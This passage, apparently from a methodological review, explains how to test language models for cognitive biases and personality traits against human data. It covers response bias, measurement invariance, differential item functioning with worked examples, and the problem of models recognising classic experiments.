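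Using the wrong population can even reverse a result. People tend to overestimate how many others share their preferences, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested language models for this effect, among other classic experiments. Each simulated participant stated a preference and estimated what percentage of the others shared it, and Bose compared the estimate with the actual percentage. The "others" were more samples of the same model, and they mostly agreed with each other. An estimate of 75% would be 15 points too high in a human group where 60% share the preference, but 15 points too low among samples where 90% do. The models underestimated agreement in every condition, by between 3.8 and 18.5 points. Bose attributes the reversal to the population and recommends comparing the estimates with an outside group instead.

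Resampling also makes results look more certain than they are. Lin warns against pseudoreplication, which means analysing dependent observations as if they were independent. A thousand answers from one model can show precisely how that model responds to a prompt, but they are evidence about only that model.

Personas produce more variety. The researcher tells the model to answer as, for example, an introverted vegan who works in marketing, then changes the description and asks again. But this means the researcher has supplied the trait. If the model claims to dislike parties after reading that it is an introvert, the answer shows that it can follow the description. The instruction can also mask the effect under study. When Bose tested whether a favour makes models more willing to comply with a later request, an agreeable persona complied every time and a disagreeable one almost never, with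 or without the favour.

A persona may also change more about the respondent than the researcher intends. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, give the example of a prompt that makes the respondent 65 years old. The model may assume the respondent is also retired, in poor health and on a lower income, so the researcher can't attribute a change in its answers to age alone. Personas are still the natural population for simulating a survey, but the researcher's claim is then about how well the model imitates a range of people, not about the model's own susceptibility to bias.

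If the claim is about differences between models, such as "GPT-3.5 Turbo is more conformist than Mistral Small", each model has to count as one respondent. Sühr and colleagues counted about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, but many of those are modified versions of a few pretrained models. Itzhak and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining tend to show similar biases, so a sample of 50 models from five families may contain little more information than a sample of five. No one knows what a representative sample of language models would be, either.

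### Separating a trait from a response bias

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) counted each model as one respondent. They tested 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 with publicly available weights and 10 proprietary, and asked whether the models differed because of the traits the tests were meant to measure or because of a response bias.

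Personality questionnaires can separate a trait from a habit of choosing high numbers because they mix two kinds of items. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item indicates more of the trait, and agreeing with a reverse-keyed item indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second, while someone who habitually chooses high numbers will agree with both.

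Let m be the midpoint of the scale, θ the respondent's trait and b their response bias. Leaving out random error, the average answers to the forward items (F) and the reverse items (R) are

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes b, and adding them removes θ. Rearranging the results gives

θ = m + (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − m

A respondent with F = 4.2 and R = 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, where m is 3, has a trait score of 3 + 0.2/2 = 3.1 and a response bias of 8.2/2 − 3 = 1.1. A test with only forward items would give this respondent a neuroticism score of 4.2, which is very high, while a test with only reverse items would give 6 − 4.0 = 2.0, which is low. The respondent is actually close to the middle and tends to choose high numbers.

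The same equations give a test for a whole population. F and R will correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in response bias. Meyer and colleagues gave each model a 300-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, at temperature 0 and with each item in a fresh conversation, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Across the five traits, the correlation between F and R ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models.

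Under this model of responding, a correlation of ρ means that response bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic variation between respondents. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so response bias accounted for 9% of that variation in people and 84% in models. Across all five traits, its share ranged from 9% to 16% in people and from 81% to 90% in models.

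Five of the models answered every item with the same number. Without them, the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74. Larger open models had only slightly less response bias than smaller ones, and the relationship with size was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models had less bias. Their typical bias was no greater than the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about double the median person's on openness and extraversion.

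### Why reliability is no protection

A consistent response bias makes a test look reliable. Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk preference that earlier researchers had given to 1,507 people, bringing the total to 29. Some were questionnaires, and others asked respondents to choose between gambles. In the gambling tasks, the position of the risky option determines which answer counts as risk-seeking, as keying does in a questionnaire. If the riskier gamble is option B in one problem and option A in the next, someone who likes risk will choose B and then A, whereas someone drawn to the letter B will choose it both times.

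On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' answers were consistent, with alphas from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to about zero, and some alphas were negative, the lowest being −0.52. A response bias would produce this pattern. It raises the answers to forward and reversed items alike, and because scoring flips the reversed items, it pushes the two sets of scores in opposite directions. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reversed items had a correlation of −0.95 with the average correlation between items in the models, compared with −0.41 in people.

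The pattern held across ten variations in how the researchers presented the questions and read the answers. The models' response bias was also larger on the risk instruments than on the personality questionnaire. This undermines one defence of bias tests, that they ask models to make decisions instead of describing themselves.

### What 56 models leave open

The percentages describe differences between models, so they can't be used to tell whether an individual model has traits. If developers trained every model to be equally agreeable, agreeableness would explain none of the differences between their answers, however strong the trait was. The questionnaire may also be the wrong instrument, since an item such as "I like to go to parties" has no clear meaning for a program that can't go to one. Meyer and colleagues accept that models might show stable profiles on tests designed for them.

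The sample is another limitation. It counts models of different sizes from the same family as separate respondents. It includes only ten proprietary models, too few to analyze separately, although these are the ones most people use. The researchers queried those ten in April and May 2026, so later releases may differ. The 29 instruments did not include anchoring, conformity or framing.

One of the gambling tasks also confounded the position of the risky option with whether the gamble involved gains or losses. This matters for framing because many people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. A model that followed this pattern would choose the same letter throughout the task, and the analysis would classify its behaviour as response bias.

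Models also appear to differ in more than response bias. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on scales such as how pleasant, concrete or moral they are. Each model rated each word five times, so the researchers could separate a model's general tendency to rate high or low from its distinctive reactions to particular words. These distinctive reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for whether a word seems masculine or feminine. A model's deviations on one scale were also easier to predict from its own deviations on other scales than from those of other models. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences affect what models do elsewhere.

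Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) interpret questionnaire results differently in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in scores. High-scoring models tended to endorse statements about inner experience and reject socially desirable ones. A pure response bias would not depend on what the statements are about, so content seems to matter more here than Meyer and colleagues' equations allow. However, human ratings of the items' content explained only 22.1% of the differences in how strongly items were related to the dimension. Under either interpretation, two models with different "empathy" scores may differ in something that has little to do with empathy.

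### Earlier and later tests of invariance

In 2023, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues had already found in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* that models often agree with opposite statements. They measured "agree bias" as the average score on forward items minus the flipped average score on reverse items. On a five-point scale this is F − (6 − R), which equals 2b in Meyer and colleagues' notation. The average was close to 0 among about a million people, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the models' values of b would be 0.3 and 0.75. The researchers suspected that training on human preferences caused the models to lean towards agreement. In the larger sample of 56 models, however, some leaned towards the low end of the scale, so a general tendency to agree can't be the whole explanation.

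Sühr and colleagues also had each of the three models answer the 60-item questionnaire under 100 personas. The answers did not divide into the five traits as people's answers do. For Llama 2, the average alpha was 0.94, but the CFI for a structure with one factor per trait was only 0.49. The human figures were 0.87 and 0.79, so this simple structure did not fit people well either. Adding subscales and a factor for the tendency to agree brought the fit for the human data to roughly acceptable levels, but no language model's data could support that version. Without an adequate structure for the language models, the researchers did not go on to compare loadings across groups.

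With newer models and more detailed personas, the structure of model answers matches that of human answers better, but not fully. Zhang and Ma built "digital twins" by giving a model detailed information about a real person and asking it to answer as that person. On one personality inventory, twins based on Gemma 4 reproduced the five expected groups of items whatever information they received. But no set of twins reached metric invariance with the human data, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings. On a second inventory, fewer than half of the items differed, and Zhang and Ma count this as partial metric invariance. However, the human answers to that inventory did not divide cleanly into five traits, and most comparisons required dropping items first, which narrows what the remaining test covers. The twins also reproduced only 5 to 11 of the 16 effects that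 the people they imitated had shown in classic bias experiments.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and compared the simulated answers with the employees' own. They combined several statistical properties into one similarity score with a maximum of 1. The best model scored 0.81. A statistical program that used no language model and learned only from other employees' answers scored 0.82, and the employees' real answers scored 0.89. The simulated respondents used a narrower range of the scale than people did, and their answers to questions about different constructs were too similar. The researchers tried to include an invariance check but left it out because the factor models did not fit reliably on the shorter subscales.

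Average scores would have hidden many of these problems. People's averages on personality scales tend to fall near the midpoint. A program that answers 4 to every item on a five-point test also averages 3 if half the items are reverse-scored, because those answers become 2s. Sühr and colleagues, who argue for replacing human tests with ones made for AI, point out that a "human-like" average is therefore very weak evidence of a human-like personality.

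### An invariance study for framing

To apply these lessons to framing, a researcher could start by writing new stories in which respondents choose between a sure option and a gamble. For example, a flood threatens 300 boxes in an archive. In the gain version, the sure option saves 100 boxes, while the gamble has a one-in-three chance of saving all 300 and otherwise saves none. The loss version describes the same sure option as losing 200 boxes and rewords the gamble to match. The usual framing score is the share of respondents who choose the sure option in the gain version minus the share who choose it in the loss version.

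A response bias that is the same in both frames cancels out in this subtraction, but only if the sure option stays in the same position. Each story therefore needs four versions, with the sure option as A and as B in each frame. The following made-up results show how often one model chooses the sure option.

| | Sure option is A | Sure option is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain frame | 90% | 60% | 75% |
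| Loss frame | 70% | 20% | 45% |

The framing effect is 75 − 45 = 30 percentage points. The model also prefers A, since it chooses the sure option 80% of the time when it is A and 40% when it is B. A researcher who always listed the sure option first in the gain frame and second in the loss frame would report an effect of 90 − 20 = 70 points. With the opposite order, the effect would be 60 − 70 = −10 points, and the model would seem to have a reversed framing bias.

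An anchoring study can use both high and low anchors to separate the pull of the anchors from the general effect of an extra question. Suppose a high anchor raises a model's estimate by 12 compared with the control, and a low anchor reduces it by 4. The pull of each anchor is (12 + 4)/2 = 8. The remaining (12 − 4)/2 = 4 is a general rise in the estimate after any extra question, wherever the anchor lies.

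Each model should count as one respondent, with its answers averaged over repeated samples, and the study should include as many separately pretrained model families as possible. The researcher also has to choose one way of reading the answers, because the option to which a chat model gives the highest initial probability often differs from the option it names in its written reply (*Probable but Not Valid*, 2026). Human respondents should see the two frames of a story in separate sessions so that they are less likely to remember their first choice.

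The human half of the study could fail before any model is tested. The later version of the decision-making competence battery achieved an alpha of 0.62 for framing. With 14 items, that implies an average correlation between items of only about 0.10. If the loadings are equal and standardised, each is the square root of that correlation, or about 0.32. Anchoring items are only slightly better, with an average correlation of 0.13. Loadings this weak are difficult to compare across groups, so the researcher would first need to find items that distinguish people more reliably.

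If one factor fits both groups, the tests can proceed through the four levels. Failure would mean something different at each.

| Level of failure | Possible meaning for a framing scale | What the researcher should avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | In people all the stories measure one susceptibility, but in models those about money and those about lives behave as separate tests | Adding up the items into one score for both groups |
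| Metric | Some stories distinguish susceptible models from resistant ones much better than they distinguish people | Comparing how framing relates to, say, numerical skill in the two groups |
| Scalar | Models shift less than equally susceptible people on some stories, perhaps because they notice that the numbers are equivalent | Saying that people are more susceptible on average |
| Strict | One group's answers contain more random variation | Comparing the reliability or spread of raw scores |

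If invariance fails, item-level tests can help find the stories responsible. A pass would be harder to interpret, because a few dozen related models may be too few to reveal even large differences in the loadings. The researcher should report how large a difference the study could have detected. Thousands of repeated samples or personas would add rows to the data without adding models.

### When a claim doesn't need invariance

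One could reasonably object that most bias experiments don't need measurement invariance. If a prompt shifts a model's answers to the 74% question, that shift is an effect of the prompt, whether or not anchoring is a trait or people respond in the same way. Lin agrees that invariance does not apply to a study of a single model. It also does not apply to an average effect over a fixed list of models, as long as the conclusion is about their answers.

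The objection has less force when someone compares two groups' scores as amounts of a construct. Saying that the models' answers moved half as far as people's only describes the answers, and it requires only a fair comparison of the same items. Anyone who concludes that the models are half as susceptible also assumes that equal susceptibility would have produced equal movement. Comparisons between models can involve the same assumption. Sühr and colleagues give the example of a general knowledge test with 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, where extra training in law could raise a model's total without making it more intelligent. Likewise, a developer could train a model on textbook framing problems and lower its framing score without making it less susceptible to framing elsewhere.

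Invariance also can't show that people and models reach their answers by the same process. A set of lookup tables, each storing one person's answers, would have the same loadings, intercepts and error variances as the people, so it would pass invariance tests at every level. Zhang and Ma accordingly treat the process that generates answers and the pattern of relations among the scores as separate parts of construct validity.

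A failure of invariance also doesn't prove that the processes differ. Suppose that people's and models' estimates both move toward an anchor only when the answer isn't stored in memory. Models store more facts, so their estimates will move less than people's on questions about well-known quantities and may move just as much on obscure ones. The gap between the two groups' intercepts will then vary from item to item, and scalar invariance will fail even though both groups follow the same rule.

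## Differential item functioning between people and models

When a test fails an invariance check, researchers will want to know which items are responsible. Suppose 75% of models and 60% of people resist the framing in one problem, meaning that they choose the same option however the problem is worded. Models may resist framing better in general, or something about this problem may help them. Differential item functioning (DIF) is a difference between groups in how they answer an item after researchers have matched them on the construct, which here is resistance to framing. This problem shows DIF if people and models who resist framing equally well on other problems still answer it differently.

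Test developers have used DIF methods since at least the 1980s, mostly to check exams. A mathematics question written in difficult prose, for example, may be harder for pupils still learning the language than for native speakers who are equally good at mathematics.

### Matching before comparing

In the following made-up example, 200 people and 40 models take a test of bias. Each item scores 1 if the respondent resists the bias and 0 otherwise. To check one item, the researcher sorts the respondents into two bands according to how many of the other items they resisted. These other items are the matching items. (Psychometricians call them anchor items, which would be confusing in a discussion of anchoring.)

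| Score on the other items | People who resist | Models that resist |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 of 100 (40%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| High | 80 of 100 (80%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| All | 120 of 200 (60%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

The models are 15 points ahead overall, but only because most of them are in the high band. Within each band, people and models do equally well, so the item shows no DIF. Two groups can also have the same average on an item that does show DIF, as Wallin and Huang (2026) point out in *Differential Item Functioning*. DIF is a reason to look at an item's content, but they add that it doesn't make the item unfair.

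Now suppose that the results for another item are as follows.

| Score on the other items | People who resist | Models that resist |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 of 100 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| High | 80 of 100 (80%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |

This time the models do better than people with similar scores. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands into a single odds ratio:

α = Σ(A·D/N) / Σ(B·C/N)

In each band, A people resist the bias and B don't, C models resist it and D don't, and N is the total number of people and models. Σ means the sum over all the bands.

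| Band | A·D/N | B·C/N |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 × 4 / 120 = 1.33 | 60 × 16 / 120 = 8.00 |
| High | 80 × 1 / 120 = 0.67 | 20 × 19 / 120 = 3.17 |
| Sum | 2.00 | 11.17 |

So α is 2.00/11.17, or about 0.18. If α were 1, as it is for the item in the first table, people and models with similar scores would have equal odds of resisting. Here the models' odds are more than five times those of people.

Researchers usually judge the size of DIF by the absolute value of the natural logarithm of α, so that an advantage for either group counts equally. The Educational Testing Service classifies DIF as negligible if |ln α| is below ln 1.5 (about 0.41), moderate from there up to ln 2 (about 0.69), and large from ln 2 upwards. For this item |ln α| is about 1.72, so its DIF is large.

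### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

DIF is uniform if the odds ratio is the same at every level of the construct, and non-uniform if it changes. In the example above, the models' odds of resisting are 6 times people's in the low band and 4.75 times in the high band, so the DIF is close to uniform.

Suppose instead that only 10 of the 20 models in the high band resist. In the low band, models then do much better than people (80% against 40%), but in the high band they do much worse (50% against 80%). These differences nearly cancel out, so α is now 0.83 and |ln α| is 0.19, which counts as negligible.

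Logistic regression can detect this pattern. It models P, the probability of resisting, as

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

R is the score on the other items, and G is 0 for people and 1 for models. β₂ measures the gap between the groups, and β₃ measures how much that gap changes as R rises. If R is 0 in the low band and 1 in the high band, β₂ is 1.79 in both versions of the example. β₃ is −0.23 in the original version, so the gap barely changes, and −3.18 in the altered one.

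Memorisation could cause non-uniform DIF in a bias test. For example, 95% of models in both the low and high bands might recognise a textbook problem and give the recommended answer. In the low band, their odds of resisting the bias would then be 28.5 times those of the people in the earlier example, but in the high band they would be only 4.75 times as high.

### Students and chatbots

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) ran what they believe is the first DIF analysis of chatbots' test answers. They used a 22-item multiple-choice chemistry test taken by 931 high school students and the 40 quantitative items of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. Both tests included images and formulas.

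The chatbots were an older and a newer model from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. The researchers gave each chatbot the whole test as a PDF 20 times, for a total of 120 runs, and asked for a list of final answers each time. For each item, they matched runs with people by their scores on all the other items.

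The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry items and 29 of the 40 entrance exam items. Logistic regression flagged ten on each test. To find out how many of these flags might be false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen people and repeated the analysis 50 times for each test. Because everyone in these placebo runs was human, any flag was a false alarm. The Mantel-Haenszel method falsely flagged many items, each in up to about 10% of the runs. Logistic regression falsely flagged none on the entrance exam but flagged chemistry items 5, 9 and 10 in more than 10% of the runs.

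Those three items barely distinguished strong students from weak ones. Their correlations with the rest of the test were 0.11, 0.08 and 0.04. The researchers therefore recommend using logistic regression only on items with a correlation of at least 0.20. This rule excludes item 5, one of the ten chemistry items that logistic regression had flagged.

Two chemistry experts then tried to explain the flags. The chatbots did better than matched students on item 12, where many students wrongly think that table salt is made of atoms rather than ions, and on item 17, about the conservation of matter. They did worse on items 6 and 7, which involve diagrams of particles, and on items 14 and 15, which combine long calculations with subtle wording.

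The experts' explanations are plausible but weakly tested. They knew which group each item favoured before they began, and they examined no unflagged items for comparison. They also credited the chatbots with keeping track of several steps in item 16 but blamed the number of steps for the chatbots' difficulty with item 14.

### Two methods that disagree about direction

The two methods give opposite results on every item that both flagged, ten on each test. Where logistic regression finds an advantage for the chatbots, Mantel-Haenszel finds a disadvantage, and vice versa. The paper gives the raw percentages of correct answers for the chemistry items, so we can check which method is more believable. Here are four of those items.

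| Chemistry item | Students correct | Chatbots correct | Logistic regression: chatbots do | Mantel-Haenszel: chatbots do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91.8% | 47.9% | Worse | Better |
| 12 | 56.3% | 86.5% | Better | Worse |
| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% | Worse | Better |
| 17 | 48.4% | 97.9% | Better | Worse |

Logistic regression flagged ten chemistry items, and its directions agree with the raw percentages on all of them. The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 17 items, and its directions are the opposite of the raw percentages on all of them. Zeinfeld and colleagues noticed this disagreement for items 6 and 7. They argue that a DIF analysis can reveal an advantage for chatbots even where students score higher, because it takes ability into account.

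This is possible in principle, but it can't explain these results. Going by the raw percentages, the chatbots averaged 16.3 correct answers on the 21 items other than item 6, compared with 14.8 for the students. Because the chatbots did better on those items, matching should make their poor result on item 6 look worse. The most likely explanation is that the Mantel-Haenszel directions are reversed, perhaps because of a mistake in coding the two groups. Switching them would make the methods agree on all 20 shared items. The placebo runs could not have revealed such a mistake, because they counted flags regardless of direction.

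The possible error doesn't affect which items the method flagged or what the experts concluded, since the experts worked from the logistic regression results. The raw percentages also show why an overall score can mislead. Students averaged about 71% on the chemistry test and chatbots about 76%, but the two groups were 40 to 50 points apart on several items. These differences went in both directions and largely cancelled out in the averages.

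### Six chatbots, 120 runs

The 120 runs are repeated samples of six models, not 120 independent respondents. A standard formula estimates how many independent respondents a clustered sample is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of runs, m is the number of runs per chatbot, and r is the correlation between runs of the same chatbot. If r were 0.8, the 120 runs would provide only as much information as 120/(1 + 19 × 0.8), or about seven, independent chatbots. The usual significance tests treat the runs as 120 independent chatbots, so they make any conclusion about chatbots in general look far more certain than it is.

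The placebo runs don't address this problem either, because each used 60 different people. A placebo closer to the chatbot data would use six people chosen at random, with each person's answers copied 20 times with a few random changes. Six people may easily share an unusual strength or weakness, so this placebo would probably produce many more false alarms.

Pooling the chatbots also hides differences between them. The 47.9% on item 6 could mean that each chatbot was right about half the time, or that some were nearly always right and others almost never. The second possibility is a real concern because the newer chatbots scored much higher overall than the older ones. The large gaps are still good evidence about these six chatbots on these items.

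### The same models in different languages

In a larger study, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) counted each model once. They gave about 100 models two benchmarks, one of 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and the other of 400 multiple-choice questions on various subjects in seven. The groups in their DIF analysis were language versions, so the analysis tested whether translation made some questions harder or easier relative to the others.

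They used the Rasch model, in which the probability of a correct answer depends only on the respondent's ability θ and the item's difficulty b:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

For matching, they used the quarter of the items whose difficulty rankings varied least between languages. They then compared the difficulty of each remaining item with its difficulty in English. On average, 48.3% of the tested mathematics items and 31.8% of the tested multiple-choice items showed significant DIF. On the multiple-choice benchmark, the rate ranged from 21% for Spanish to 69% for Swahili. Across both benchmarks, the average shift in difficulty was enough to change a model's chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points, and by about 38 points for the items with significant DIF.

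These percentages exclude the matching items, which the researchers chose for their stability. If none of those items showed DIF, the rate for the whole set of mathematics problems would be about 36%. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so translation might affect larger ones less. Even so, the same models answered each version, and a faithful translation should preserve a question's meaning. It isn't safe to assume that the items in a bias test will work the same way after translation.

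Differences between people and models may be even more common. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared how hard benchmark questions are for models with several measures of how hard they are for people. The correlations were weak on one set of science questions and mostly absent or negative on another benchmark. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) had already proposed comparing item difficulties in this way and following up large differences with a DIF analysis. However, a DIF analysis works best when most items do not show DIF.

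### The circularity of matching

Matching assumes that the other items measure the same thing in people and in models, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. In the chemistry test, for example, the Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 17 of 22 items for DIF, so most of the items in each matching score were suspect. *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* explains that a total score is a good basis for matching only if no item shows DIF or the DIF effects cancel out, and calls both assumptions unlikely.

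Suppose that the log-odds of resisting the bias in item i are θ + d_i for people and θ + d_i + δ_i for models, where δ_i is the item's DIF. If we add the same number to every model's θ and subtract it from every δ_i, the predicted answers stay exactly the same, so we can't determine which description is right, however much data we collect. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) states that, without further assumptions, nobody can separate DIF from a difference between the groups in the construct.

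Wallin and Huang illustrate this with five items. The table applies their figures to people and models.

| Assumption | DIF for items 1 to 5 | Models' average θ, compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Items 1 to 3 have no DIF | 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8 | Equal |
| Item 5 has no DIF | −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2, 0 | 0.8 higher |

Both rows predict the same answers. In the first, people and models are equally resistant to the bias, and two items favour models. In the second, models are more resistant, and four items favour people.

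A DIF analysis therefore cannot detect a shift that all the items share. If δ were 0.8 for every item, the analysis would flag none of them, and the models would simply appear more resistant. Response bias, which Meyer and colleagues found to be the main difference between models on personality questionnaires, could cause such a shift. For example, if the unbiased option always came first and the models tended to choose the first option, every item would favour them by a similar amount.

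One common remedy is purification, in which researchers remove flagged items from the matching score and repeat the analysis until the results stop changing. Another is to choose the description that makes the DIF effects as small as possible overall. In the Rasch model, this means assuming that the median item has no DIF. That assumption is correct for the five items above if items 1 to 3 have no DIF, because the median of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 is 0.

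Suppose a test has three textbook problems that the models recognise and two invented ones that they don't. If recognition raises the models' log-odds by 0.8, the true DIF effects are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0 and 0. The median is 0.8, so the method would treat the textbook problems as free of DIF and flag the two invented ones as biased against models. Purification can fail in the same way if most of the items it starts from are contaminated.

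Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, compare items in pairs, because a shift that affects both items equally leaves the difference between them unchanged. Their method could show that a textbook problem is easier relative to an invented one for models than for people, but not which of the two problems is responsible.

Researchers must also decide whether to include the item they are checking in the matching score. Zeinfeld and colleagues left it out so that it couldn't influence the score, but *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* recommends including it because earlier studies found that this made detection more accurate. Neither choice helps if the remaining items are unsound.

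### Groups that do not overlap

Matching also requires people and models with similar scores. If every model resists at least 28 of 30 biases and no person resists more than 20, no person can be matched with a model. Logistic regression will still produce an estimate, but only by extending each group's curve to scores that nobody in that group has.

Zeinfeld and colleagues dealt with this by removing people whose scores fell outside the range of the chatbots' scores. This makes the comparison fairer but limits the conclusion to the people who remain. The problem may be common, because models often vary less than people do. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) gives this lack of variation as one of two main reasons why simulated test-takers' answers don't match human results.

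### Several abilities in one score

Respondents matched on a single score can also have little in common. Suppose a chemistry test is half calculations and half diagrams. A student gets 70% right on both halves, while a chatbot gets 90% on the calculations and 50% on the diagrams. Their totals are equal, so a DIF analysis will treat them as equally able, and every diagram item will seem to disadvantage the chatbot. Matching them on each skill separately might remove the DIF. Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of their results.

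Bias tests can have the same problem, because answers to an anchoring question depend on what the respondent knows as well as on how susceptible they are to anchors. When Zhang and Ma tested anchoring by asking how many countries Africa has, one model gave the correct answer, 54, 99.95% of the time. Matching people and models on other anchoring items would not remove the effect of this knowledge unless those items were equally easy for the model.

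Even tests of the same bias may draw on different abilities in people. Aczel and colleagues found that tasks for one bias could differ significantly in how strongly they correlated with a test of reflective thinking. They suggest that some tasks require people to suppress a tempting first answer, while others depend more on general cognitive capacity. They therefore warn against treating such tasks as interchangeable, but adding them into one matching score treats them that way.

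### The missing study

The chemistry test, the entrance exam and the translated benchmarks all measure ability, and their questions have correct answers. No published study appears to have tested anchoring, conformity or framing items for DIF between people and models. Zhang and Ma come closest, but they tested invariance only for personality questionnaires, not for their 16 bias experiments.

Other work is less directly related to DIF between people and models. *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas* looked for DIF between male and female personas on a depression questionnaire, and found patterns that differed from those in human data. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) used the Rasch model to compare human and generated answers, but states in its reporting checklist that invariance between the two sources "is not established".

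A study of bias items would need a different statistical model, because a bias is a change in answers between a control and a treatment prompt. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they measure a drug's effect with a questionnaire. Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024), in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, analysed data on 5,313 patients from 24 antidepressant trials. The drugs reduced depression on average, but the standard deviation of the effect across the 17 items of the depression scale was nearly as large as the average effect. Simulations showed that ignoring such variation could make standard errors up to 50% too small.

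Gilbert and colleagues let each item have its own treatment effect, which they describe as equivalent to uniform DIF caused by the treatment. With an anchor, a majority opinion or a change of frame as the treatment, a researcher could extend their model to compare people with language models:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ_j + b_i + d_i·G_j + (s_j + e_i + k_i·G_j)·T

P is the probability that respondent j chooses the tempting option in item i. T is 0 for the control prompt and 1 for the treatment prompt, and G_j is 0 for a person and 1 for a model. The terms outside the brackets describe the control answers: θ_j is the respondent's general tendency to choose tempting options, b_i is the appeal of the tempting option in item i, and d_i is any extra appeal it has for models. Inside the brackets, s_j is the respondent's susceptibility to the bias, e_i is how strongly the item triggers the bias, and k_i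 is how much more strongly the item triggers it in models.

The researcher would look for items where k_i is not 0. An ordinary DIF analysis of the treatment answers would mix k_i with d_i, and could flag an item just because models tend to choose the tempting option even in the control prompt. Each person could see the treatment version of a random half of the items and the control version of the rest, while each model could answer both versions of every item.

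Some materials already exist. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) uses decision scenarios for nine biases, including anchoring and framing, each with three options that reflect different degrees of bias. Berthet and de Gardelle's inventory links to human tasks for 41 biases. Most of the items should be new stories, but including a few textbook problems would help test whether models resist a bias partly by recognising the experiment. If they do, k_i should be lower for the textbook problems than for the invented ones.

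The study would need many separately trained models. If it tested 200 people and 40 independent models, and about half of each group resisted the bias on an item, the standard error of ln α would be roughly 0.35. The researcher would then have an 80% chance of detecting DIF only if the models' odds of resisting differed from people's by a factor of about 2.6, which is well inside the "large" category. Testing 30 items at the 5% significance level would also produce one or two false alarms on average. The analysis would therefore need a correction for multiple tests, such as the one Dhar and colleagues used.

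The circularity would remain, because adding 0.5 to every k_i and subtracting 0.5 from every model's s_j would leave the predictions unchanged. A researcher could not tell from the data alone whether models are less susceptible in general or whether all the stories affect them less. The researcher would have to choose the matching items before seeing the results and justify each one, for example on the grounds that neither group could have seen its content before. If other reasonable choices changed which items showed DIF, only the comparisons between items would be safe to report.

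## Recognised experiments, wording effects and refusals

The training data of language models probably includes the classic bias problems, people's answers to them and the correct answers. A model can therefore score as biased or unbiased on these problems without having a human-like bias. The wording of the prompt and the model's refusals can also create or hide an effect.

### Recall, script and disposition

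A model that gives the typical human answer to a famous problem may be recalling the published result. Or it may be following a script. Once it identifies the experiment, or the prompt names it, the model behaves as participants are known to behave. Or it may have a disposition, a tendency that operates without any reference to psychology. Unlike recall, which works only on published material, a script can work on any story with the experiment's structure. A script can also hide a bias if the model has learned to give the answer that textbooks recommend.

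A model can identify what a test measures without being able to reproduce its text. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to reproduce items from four well-known questionnaires. The models' versions averaged 0.31 on a measure of similarity in meaning to the real items, and a short definition of the relevant trait scored 0.32, so most models reproduced little of the actual items. But they matched items to traits almost perfectly. When GPT-5 was asked to aim for a particular score on an item, it missed by 0.10 points on average, compared with about 2 points for random answers. Han and colleagues count all of this as contamination, but a model could identify what "I worry about things" measures without having been trained on an anxiety questionnaire.

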